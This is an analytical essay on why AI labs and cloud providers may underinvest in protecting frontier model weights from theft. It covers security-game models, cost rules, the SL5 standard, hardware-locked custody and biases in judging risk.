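This answers the objection that the two-custodian game has two equilibria only if protection costs between 180 and 200. With ten custodians, the range is 77 to 200. But few models have ten custodians, and with three or four the range is still fairly narrow.

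When custodians hold full copies of the weights, their risks are more tightly linked than the example assumes. A thief who robs the partner gets the same weights, so the risk from an unprotected partner should be the partner's full 0.2 chance of theft, not 0.1. Protection is then worth only 160 to a custodian whose partner is unprotected, and the bad equilibrium costs each custodian 360.

Another difference is that the basic model keeps the probabilities fixed, while real attackers look for easy targets. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) lets the risk to unprotected parties rise as more of the others protect themselves, which gives those still unprotected a stronger reason to do the same, as happens with burglar alarms. But a homeowner with an alarm gains when the burglar goes next door, while a developer gains nothing when the thief goes to its cloud partner, because the thief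 still gets the developer's weights.

### Tipping

A few parties can sometimes move everyone from the bad equilibrium to the good one. Economists call this tipping, and Heal and Kunreuther's computer-network example is easy to apply here. Suppose a large cloud company passes a loss on to the others with probability 0.5. A developer and a smaller cloud company each have a direct risk of 0.1 and pass a loss on with probability 0.1. A theft costs each party 1,000, and protection costs the developer and the smaller cloud company 85 each.

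If nobody else buys protection, it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 45 to the developer and the same to the smaller cloud, so neither buys it. If the large cloud protects itself, the value to each rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90, and both buy it.

The change can also spread in steps. If protection costs the smaller cloud 95, it does not buy it at first. Once the large cloud and then the developer have bought protection, the smaller cloud faces no outside risk, so protection is worth the full 100 and it buys too.

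Heal and Kunreuther prove that in a network like this, the smallest group that can tip the rest into buying protection consists of the members most likely to pass a loss on. A government or industry body could therefore concentrate on the custodian most likely to do so instead of persuading all of them. But tipping only works on parties that would want protection if everyone else had it. A cloud company that would lose 200 from a theft, and faces a 0.1 risk of one through its own systems, will not pay more than 20 for protection, whatever the others do.

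### The Gordon–Loeb rule

Protection in these games is all or nothing, but a real custodian chooses how much to spend. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain conditions, a firm should spend at most 1/e (about 37%) of the loss it would expect without further protection.

The exponential formula from the behavioural models shows where the number comes from. Let E be the expected loss without further protection. Each unit of defence costs u, and x units multiply the chance of theft by exp(−x). The firm wants to minimise

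E × exp(−x) + ux

The last unit is just worth buying when E × exp(−x) = u, so the best x is ln(E/u) and the best total spending is u × ln(E/u). As a share of E, this spending is ln(r)/r, where r = E/u. The share is largest at r = e, where it equals 1/e.

The rule requires each extra dollar to cut the remaining chance of theft by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. All-or-nothing protection breaks this condition. In the two-custodian game, for example, a custodian with a protected partner is right to spend 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200, or 92.5% of the loss. Some measures at RAND's higher security levels, such as moving weight storage to a completely isolated network, may also be hard to buy in small amounts.

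Even where the rule holds, 37% of expected loss is only the upper limit on optimal security spending. A lab that spends 10% may be spending the right amount, so a low ratio is not evidence that it misjudged the odds.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. Cloud B, for example, has a 3% yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $200 million and cost others $7 billion. We will assume that the developer bears $3 billion of that $7 billion and the public bears $4 billion, and that each $10 million of yearly spending cuts the remaining chance of theft by 63%.

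| Losses that cloud B takes into account | Expected yearly loss with no further spending | Best yearly spending | Chance of theft that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $6 million | $0 | 3% |
| Its own and the developer's | $96 million | $22.6 million | 0.31% |
| Everyone's | $216 million | $30.7 million | 0.14% |

All three rows satisfy the 37% rule. It is rational for cloud B to spend nothing, even though spending $30.7 million would be best for everyone together. In this example, getting cloud B to count the developer's loss closes about three quarters of the spending gap.

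### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How much custodians underspend also depends on how their efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases: total effort, weakest link and best shot. *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting* (Hota and Sundaram, 2015) gives a formula for each, in which every party chooses an effort between 0 and 1. The chance of a successful attack is 1 minus the average effort under total effort, 1 minus the lowest effort under weakest link, and 1 minus the highest under best shot.

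In a simple example, three custodians with unbiased estimates of the risk would each lose 1,000 in a theft, and each can make a full effort to prevent it for 400. If protection depends on their combined effort, one custodian's full effort lowers everyone's risk by a third. That saves the custodian 333, less than the 400 it pays, so none of them makes any effort and each loses 1,000. If all three made a full effort, each would pay only 400.

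In the weakest-link case, where the weights are only as secure as their least protected copy, no custodian can free ride, because one that does less than the others lowers its own security too. But none gains by doing more than the least protected custodian, so they can all get stuck at any common level of protection, including none.

In the best-shot case, one custodian's full effort protects all three. That custodian pays 400 and the other two pay nothing, which is the cheapest way to protect everyone. But each would rather one of the others paid, so they may waste time waiting for someone else to act.

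| Case | Custody arrangement it resembles | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A thief must get through several companies' defences in turn, or the companies jointly fund a shared key system | Everyone contributes too little |
| Weakest link | Each company holds a complete, usable copy | The company with the least to lose sets the level |
| Best shot | A thief needs a piece of the key from every company, so the strongest holder can stop the theft | Each waits for another to pay |

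Frontier models usually seem to be held as separate copies at several companies, so the weakest-link case is the most relevant. In that case, a cloud company's small stake can also weaken the developer's own defences. Suppose the developer has $3 billion to lose and starts with the same 3% chance of theft as cloud B. If it held the only copy, it would spend $22 million a year on protection. But if cloud B stays at 3% and the thief gets one attempt, the developer gains nothing by protecting its own copy, because the thief will go to cloud B instead.

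### Competition, public harm and the cloud provider's smaller stake

Security takes time as well as money, and a developer that stops to build it may lose customers to faster rivals. Suppose protection costs 185 directly and another 25 in lost sales. The total, 210, exceeds the 200 that protection saves in the two-custodian game, so the developer doesn't buy it even if its cloud partner is well protected. If all its rivals accepted the same delay, the developer would avoid most of the lost sales.

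Anthropic gives an incentive-based reason for limiting its own promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

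Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

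Some of Anthropic's other commitments follow the logic of the two-custodian game. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models if necessary. But it expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether this condition is met. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety frameworks that made some safeguards depend on what other developers did.

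These statements are good evidence that labs think of security as an incentive problem, but weaker evidence that incentives are the real cause of low spending, since a company has an obvious reason to blame its rivals when it doesn't want to make a promise. They also cover safety measures of all kinds, not only the protection of weights. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. If competition prevents spending, it seems to do so mainly at the higher levels.

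Competition doesn't always reduce safety spending, either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which bear the cost of its errors. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it invests before negotiating its fees and its customers keep part of the gain. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and doesn't consider theft. Customers also notice a chatbot's errors far more easily than poor weight security, so they are less likely to reward a company for securing its weights well.

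Harm to the public is a more robust reason to expect underinvestment, because the developer doesn't bear most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief who removes a model's safeguards faces none of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a rival country could wipe out years of a nation's technological advantage by stealing weights. Public harm also links rival labs that share no weights. If a competitor's equally dangerous model is likely to leak anyway, a lab prevents less harm by guarding its own, for the same reason that protection is worth 180 rather than 200 when a partner is unprotected.

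The gap between the developer's loss and the cloud provider's is real but probably easier to close, because a handful of large companies that already have contracts with each other can negotiate over security in a way that millions of potential victims can't. A cloud company that lost OpenAI's weights might also lose other customers, so its stake could be much larger than the $200 million in the example. If incentives explain weak protection, the main reason is probably that the public has no part in these negotiations.

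### Contracts, liability and mandates

A developer can pay its cloud provider to protect the weights better. In the weakest-link example, the developer's best plan is to pay for about $15 million of protection at each company. That lowers the chance of theft at each company to 0.67% and the developer's total expected cost, including the $30 million it spends, from $90 million a year to $50 million. The developer would have to check that the work was done, which is hard when the weights are in an account it can't enter. A useful contract would therefore include independent audits and a payment that depends on passing them.

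Liability would make a custodian pay for the losses it causes others. In the two-custodian game, an unprotected custodian would then face its own expected loss of 200 plus its partner's of 100, so it would buy protection at any price below 300. But courts would need to establish where the theft began. Kunreuther and Heal note that tracing the bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103 took months of forensic work, and a stolen file may carry no sign of which company lost it. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

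An insurer could help if it covered both custodians, because it could require both to protect the weights and offer each a discount of 200, which is more than the 185 that protection costs. An insurer that covers only one custodian, and knows that the other is unprotected, would offer a discount of at most 180.

Governments can change the incentive to protect directly. In the two-custodian game, fining an unprotected custodian slightly more than 5 makes protection the better choice whatever the other custodian does. Both then protect, so neither pays the fine, and each custodian's cost falls from 280 to 185. With ten holders connected like computers on a network, the fine would have to exceed about 108. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay it.

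A mandate also works. In the two-equilibrium case, companies stuck without protection should welcome one that binds everybody, because it cuts each company's total cost from 280 to 185, as the fine does. The game leaves out some drawbacks of real mandates. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

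Companies could also organise themselves. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. Developers could similarly agree not to place weights with any cloud provider below a certain security level, though competition law might treat such an agreement as collusion. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that US policymakers clarify when AI companies may coordinate on safety, and that governments use their purchases to reward secure AI.

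### Taxes that charge for other people's protection

The Purdue group has also designed a system of taxes and payments for shared networks. In *TASHAROK*, Abdallah and Naghizadeh adapt two methods from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to lead self-interested people to a good collective result. A central authority calculates the best allocation for everyone, then taxes or pays each defender to make that allocation acceptable to them.

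Under the "Externality" mechanism, each defender pays a tax in proportion to the benefit it gets from other defenders' spending. A model developer would pay a lot, because it gains most when a cloud company improves its security. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a defender receives a payment for helping to lower the total cost, so a cloud company with little of its own at stake would have a reason to protect other people's assets.

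Abdallah and Naghizadeh prove that no such tax system can guarantee the best allocation in every network without sometimes paying out more than it collects. Voluntary participation makes this harder because a custodian that stays out still benefits when the others protect themselves, so the authority may have to pay it to join. A government could cover the deficit or make participation compulsory, but a private association of labs might not be able to do either.

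In one simulation, the planner's allocation reduced total losses by 66.8% compared with the allocations two strongly biased defenders chose for themselves. That figure combines the effects of bias and selfishness, so it doesn't show how much improving incentives alone could reduce losses. An authority setting these allocations would need to know each company's losses and the effect of its spending, which the companies may not know and would have reasons to misreport.

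All of this assumes that custodians are selfish but not hostile. *Selfish or Malicious* (Abdallah, Woods and Cason, 2026) adds defenders who try to maximise the total loss. A tax would be unlikely to change a custodian's behaviour if a foreign state had infiltrated its security team.

### What the law requires

Existing laws rely mainly on disclosure. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

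California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification, and to follow it. The law sets no minimum level of security, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the example above, cloud B would have to spend $30.7 million a year to reach the level of security that is best for everyone. The fine alone would do little, though the publicity might matter more.

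Article 55 of the EU's AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate" by reference to RAND's levels or any other fixed scale.

These duties fall on the company that develops the model and don't seem to extend to a cloud company that only hosts another developer's weights. But the EU provision covers the model's physical infrastructure, which often belongs to a cloud company, so a developer that wants to comply has a reason to demand better protection in its hosting contracts.

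## The case that feasibility and the value of weights limit spending

The behavioural and incentive accounts both rest on the assumption that better protection is available. It may not be available, or it may cost more than the weights are worth. A lab could then be well short of SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, without misjudging any probabilities or shifting any losses onto others.

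*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with recent security reviews told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had itself described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, adding that no frontier developer meets the bar for protecting against them. A common obstacle may explain why every leading company falls short here, though common incentives would produce the same pattern.

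### What the SL5 standard requires

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier labs. It published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In May 2025 Thiergart gave the goal as three years, so the target date has hardly moved.

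The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers only measures that labs must plan years ahead. After an update in June, it had 43 controls in ten families. These supplement a general US government catalogue of security controls, and a lab would also need many ordinary measures.

The design centres on a network with no outside connections, on which the lab trains and runs its protected models. "Weight enclaves" within this network hold the weights. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if nobody notices a theft. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take almost four months. The same connection could still carry about 25 answers a second of 1,000 tokens each.

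That works for a model that a lab uses internally, but much less well for a popular product. A service that sends a million such answers a minute produces a terabyte of legitimate text in a little over four hours. A developer could split the traffic among many enclaves with lower limits, but each enclave would hold another copy to guard. The draft also allows no publicly accessible systems on the network, so a lab couldn't meet this standard for a model it sells on Bedrock. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, which, unlike labs that depend on sales, would earn more from using its best model than from selling access to it.

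Three parts of the standard take years to arrange:

- **Buildings.** Protected rooms follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, radio shielding goes in during construction, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors.
- **Chips.** AI chips must be able to keep the weights from the computer that hosts them, even if an attacker controls that computer. Manufacturers have to build this in before they finalise a chip's design. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for part of this protection. The task force's *Open Questions* include whether suitable chips will be available in time.
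- **Staff.** Anyone entering a protected room alone needs the highest of five clearances, and even then two cleared people must be present. The lab screens them again every 13 months. A private company can't investigate people as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting would be good enough.

A company could not buy all these protections immediately, even if it wanted to, and there is no settled official specification to build to. The US standards agency, NIST, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as an initial public draft in July 2026. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes the draft as voluntary groundwork for later guidelines.

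### What high security would cost

Published estimates of the cost and time needed to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) are rough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and considers it unlikely without US government support. That figure seems to cover entire data centres, which would be very expensive even without the extra security, so the cost of the security alone is unclear. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

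Tens of billions is less daunting compared with what the industry already spends. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, notes that US data centre operators plan to invest hundreds of billions a year. It adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to add later. A company that has already built its data centres would therefore pay more to secure them now than it would have before construction, and it may be sensible not to refit them even if the original design was a mistake.

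Lost research speed could matter more than construction costs, but there doesn't seem to be a published figure for it. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that any decision to contain a suspected intrusion must account for lost computing time. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, stopping 200,000 chips for a day would waste $9.6 million.

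If a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and SL5 makes that research 10% less productive, the slowdown costs it about $1 billion a year. The developer in the earlier example had $3 billion to lose and a 3% yearly chance of theft, so its expected loss was $90 million a year, and even perfect protection would not be worth $1 billion. SL5 would be worth that much only if it cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 33 percentage points, or by 14 points if the lab counted everyone's $7.2 billion loss. If a theft could do $100 billion of damage, a cut of one point would be enough. Whether SL5 is worth its cost therefore depends mostly on how much damage a theft would do, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on the probability of theft.

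### Can anyone stop a top-priority state operation?

By definition, SL5 only has to "plausibly" thwart such an operation, so it doesn't guarantee protection. Some of RAND's experts think no system could seriously hinder one, and there are good reasons for their view. Staff have to use the weights every day, so the weights can't be locked in a vault. An attacker with a billion dollars and several years can bribe an employee, tamper with a chip before delivery or look for unknown flaws, and needs to succeed only once. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy adds that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

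Part of the case for optimism is that model weights are large. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and copying that much data out unnoticed is hard, especially through a connection with a strict physical limit on its transfer rate. A defender can therefore lose control of some computers and still prevent the theft of the weights.

In an August 2026 report, RAND argues that companies could build SL5 data centres now, with proven technology, if the centres only run finished models. The design uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. But its software is fixed and its connections are limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

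This conflicts less with the task force's 2028/2029 target than it first appears, because the RAND design protects only a finished model doing a narrow job. The task force also wants to protect training and research, where code changes constantly and outside data must come in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against such an operation.

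SL5 looks attainable for a model that few people use, but unproven for one that a lab is still developing or selling widely. Nobody can fully demonstrate it in advance, because a test team with less than a state's resources can find weaknesses but can't rule out others. Still, a defence that eventually fails may be worth having if it delays a rival's first copy, for example from 2027 to 2029.

### How quickly weights lose value

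Developers replace their models every few months. Older weights are still useful, but rivals can match them for less and less money. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took $200 million of computing would take $100 million after eight months and $25 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The pace may have changed since 2023, and only rivals that know the better algorithms would save this money.

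We can roughly assume that the same rate applies to the developer's $3 billion stake, and keep the starting risk and return on spending from the earlier example.

| Age of the model | What its theft would cost the developer | Expected yearly loss with no further spending | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $3 billion | $90 million | $22.0 million |
| 8 months | $1.5 billion | $45 million | $15.0 million |
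| 16 months | $750 million | $22.5 million | $8.1 million |
| 24 months | $375 million | $11.3 million | $1.2 million |

Each time the weights' value halves, the optimal spending on protecting them falls by $6.9 million, so after two years almost nothing is worth spending. This is a sound reason to guard old models lightly. It is a much weaker reason to neglect the building where a lab keeps its weights, because a secure building outlasts many generations of models and always holds a new one worth $3 billion.

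A thief's gain also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If a model's value halves every eight months, an open model that is six months behind has 59% of the value of the best closed one, so theft adds the other 41%. Theft adds 23% if the gap is three months and 65% if it is a year. If the developer's loss shrinks in proportion to the thief's gain, a six-month gap lowers the optimal spending on protecting a new model from $22 million to about $13 million.

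The gap between open and closed models varies by task, so no single figure for it fits this calculation. An open model might match a closed one at answering exam questions well before it can do a week of programming or find flaws in secure software. The thief presumably cares most about the abilities that open models lack, so a small average gap can understate the value of stealing the weights.

### Other ways to catch up

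A rival can train its own model to imitate a better model's answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require the weights. The SL5 draft therefore lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, but a company that sells answers can't keep them all secret. If distillation narrows the gap between the two models, it lowers the extra value of stealing the weights, as a good open-weight model does, and better protection of the weights doesn't prevent it.

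Research ideas can leak as well. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The report identifies 44 kinds of attack. Participating experts rated attacks through people, and weaknesses in staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. They were thinking partly of well-meaning employees who say too much at a conference.

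A stolen idea can be worth more than stolen weights because it may improve every later model, not just one. If a rival can easily learn a lab's methods, very expensive protection for the weights seems to leave the easier route open. Protecting ideas as strictly as weights would be harder. At the two highest levels of protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for ideas, labs would have to limit what each researcher knows and restrict researchers' travel and communication.

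But ideas are not a complete substitute for weights, because a rival with only the ideas still has to train a model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, so poor weight security can leak ideas too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat suitable weight protection as the base for protecting ideas. They also accept that a lab might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

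### Why a short lead can still be dangerous

A stolen model can do damage even if it is ahead of other models only briefly. If it is unusually good at cyberattacks, the thief could immediately use it against software whose owners haven't yet fixed the flaws. The thief could still have stolen files or hidden access to a power grid after better models came out. And if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can use it to help build the next one. The eight-month rate is therefore a better measure of the cost of copying a model than of the harm from its theft.

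Each model's value falls with age, but new models start out more capable. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that security at frontier companies was falling behind the growing strategic value of their weights. They thought many labs still had habits closer to those of a university or start-up.

Long lead times are another reason not to wait. If suitable chips and buildings take three years, a lab that starts when its model becomes dangerous enough to need them will be three years late. This is why the task force wants to give labs the option of SL5 without making them adopt it now. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a lab's head of security, recommends starting with slow jobs that barely affect researchers. A lab could lay the extra network cables and leave them unused, or find out which outside websites its staff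 would miss on an isolated network. The high cost of full SL5 does not justify skipping steps like these.

Waiting may also become riskier as attacks get cheaper. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to an Axios story in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

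All the calculations based on the developer's stake leave out harm to outsiders, so Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat lab security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Feasibility is also a poor explanation for gaps at the lower levels. In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully put in place, and judged that most were achievable within about a year if companies made them a priority. An outsider can therefore infer more about anyone's judgement from the absence of a cheap, available and effective measure than from the absence of an isolated data centre, which is very weak evidence.

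### Locking weights to approved hardware

Hardware-bound custody could also change the cost of protecting a model at several companies. This protection is expensive partly because each company needs its own trusted staff and well-defended servers. Hardware-bound custody replaces some of that trust with encryption. Each company stores an encrypted copy, and the key goes only to chips verified to be running approved software.

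In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for restricting model weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains the procedure. To run the model, a program first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The hardware returns a signed statement that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to an encryption key for that session. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the statement is fresh and that the certificates have not been revoked, and then sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key. The developer can also withdraw permission later, but this can't recall a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

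The broker is a choke point for the stored copies. To use invented prices, suppose that guarding each copy separately costs $15 million a year, and that a broker providing equal protection costs $20 million a year plus $5 million for each copy. The two arrangements cost the same for two copies, and the broker saves $10 million a year for three. The delay from the checks seems manageable. NVIDIA says the hardware check usually happens once, at startup, and doesn't delay individual requests. Encrypting the traffic to the chip does slow the work somewhat, particularly when the data is sent in small pieces.

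OPAQUE reports that it ran the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The demonstration that outsiders can try proves less, because it runs in one ordinary program with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the procedure's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. A terabyte of weights also wouldn't fit on one H100, which has about 80 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model needs many chips working together, and OPAQUE's reported trial doesn't show that the data passing between them can be protected.

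Anthropic has published design principles, written with the security company Irregular, for running a model without exposing its weights to the machine's operator. NVIDIA proposes a design in which a developer keeps sole control of its weights even when the model runs on a customer's premises.

Custodians still need to defend the chips. Pogorelec points out that a signature can be valid even if an attacker made it with a key extracted from the hardware, and researchers have documented physical attacks of this kind. If every custodian uses the same chip, one flaw could expose every copy. Using different chips avoids that but brings back the weakest-link problem, because weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them, as elsiejang1 observes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement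 its NVIDIA chips, so it would need the lock to work on all three companies' chips.

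## Does misjudging probability lower total spending?

Misjudging probability can raise or lower total spending, depending on whether a developer inflates the risk or ignores it. The developer in the earlier example faces a 3% yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $3 billion. If it knows those odds, its best budget for protection is $22 million a year. If it acts on odds inflated by Prelec's function with α = 0.65, it spends about $65 million. If it decides the risk is too small to think about, it spends nothing.

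### Four ways to misjudge a small risk

Probability weighting inflates small risks, which leads people to overpay for protection against them. At α = 0.65, a 3% risk looks like 10.4%. The tendency to overpay is strongest for measures that promise to remove a risk completely. A cut from 4% to 3% looks like 1.4 percentage points, while a cut from 1% to zero looks like 6.7. No measure can completely protect weights that a custodian's staff use every day, so this preference for complete protection probably matters less here than it does for, say, insurance.

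People who show probability neglect respond to how bad an outcome is and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion makes this worse, though it also happens without emotion. In one survey he describes, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when three times the benefit should be worth about three times the price. In another study, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million.

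Neglecting probability can make spending too high or too low. Suppose the developer budgets $10 million a year against theft whatever the odds. If the true yearly risk is 0.1%, the best budget is zero, so it overspends. If the true risk is 2%, the best budget is about $18 million, so it underspends. Sunstein's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* stresses overspending. It describes people who value removing two risks almost equally when one is 20 or more times as likely as the other, and holds that companies and governments overreact in the same way. But Sunstein also notes that people who neglect probability may treat a real risk as if it didn't exist. He later writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong. Whether neglect leads to overspending or underspending therefore depends on whether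 the people who set the budget have a theft vividly in mind.

Economists who study insurance, including Kunreuther, have also proposed a threshold of concern, a level of probability below which people act as if the risk were zero. Sunstein reports an insurance experiment by McClelland and colleagues in which responses split into two groups. People would pay little or nothing for cover below some level of risk, and far more than the expected loss above it. A threshold lowers spending on any risk that falls under it, and whether a risk falls under it can depend on how someone states it. Cloud B's 3% yearly chance of theft is about 0.06% a week and 14% over five years. A manager could easily dismiss the weekly figure and worry about the five-year one.

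The remaining mistake comes from learning about a risk through experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of this with 100 students in Haifa. Half of them read the odds of each gamble on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons. They could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, then chose one to play for real money.

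One of the six problems resembles a decision about security. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Among those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Most students stopped after a few presses (the median was 15 for both buttons together). Across the problems, 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied, and many never saw it.

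However, experience doesn't make people careless about every danger. In another problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take an 80% chance of losing 4. The certain loss was chosen by 56% of the button-pressers and 28% of the other group, because the rare event was losing nothing. A company that sees phishing emails every day and has never seen a theft of weights could therefore spend generously on stopping the emails and too little on protecting the weights. This would misallocate its security budget, but it would lower the total only if the money not spent on the weights went outside security.

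Researchers dispute how much of this underweighting of rare events comes from bad luck in small samples. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people sample rare events too seldom, which would leave prospect theory intact, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Barron and Ursino think sampling error is only part of the explanation. The dispute hardly matters for a security budget, because a manager who has never experienced a theft will underspend under either explanation.

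### When distorted odds lower spending

Probability weighting can raise or lower spending on protection, depending on the level of risk. Prelec's curve is steep near 0% and 100% and flatter in between. At α = 0.65, cutting the risk of theft from 90% to 60% feels like a fall of 27 percentage points instead of 30, so people undervalue the protection. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% feels like a fall of 11 points instead of 9, so they overvalue it. For small changes, people overvalue protection when the risk is below about 7% or above about 83%, and undervalue it in between.

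A custodian decides whether to spend one more dollar based on the risk that remains, so that risk matters more than the risk it started with. Without bias, the developer with a 3% risk would spend until 0.33% remained. That is well inside the range where bias makes more protection look more valuable than it is, so bias almost triples the developer's budget.

Now suppose the thief is a state that would succeed with probability 90%, and that each $600 million spent on defence cuts the remaining chance by 63%. The loss is still $3 billion. An unbiased developer spends about $900 million and accepts a remaining risk of 20%. A developer with α = 0.65 stops at about $650 million and a risk of 30%, because each further cut in that range looks too small to justify its cost. So the same bias raises spending against thieves who are cheap to stop and lowers it against those who are expensive to stop.

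Overestimating the chance of theft also does little to raise spending by a custodian with a small stake. Cloud B's $5 million upgrade would cut its chance of theft from 3% to 2% and actually save it only $2 million a year. At α = 0.65 the saving looks like $3.2 million, and no other value of α makes it look noticeably larger, so cloud B still declines the upgrade. Misjudging probability therefore can't substitute for making cloud B care about other people's losses.

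### Games in which players choose how much to spend

Those calculations treat each custodian in isolation. In *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, Hota and Sundaram study players who misjudge probabilities in the total-effort, weakest-link and best-shot games. Unlike the attack-graph models, these games have no fixed budget, so they can show how misjudgment affects total spending.

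In the total-effort game, the chance of a successful attack is 1 minus the average effort, so each of the N players can lower it by 1/N by making a full effort. If full effort costs b and a successful attack costs each player L, an unbiased player who makes a full effort gains L/N and pays b. When the cost ratio Nb/L is below 1, every unbiased player makes a full effort and attacks never succeed. When it is above 1, nobody makes any effort and attacks always succeed.

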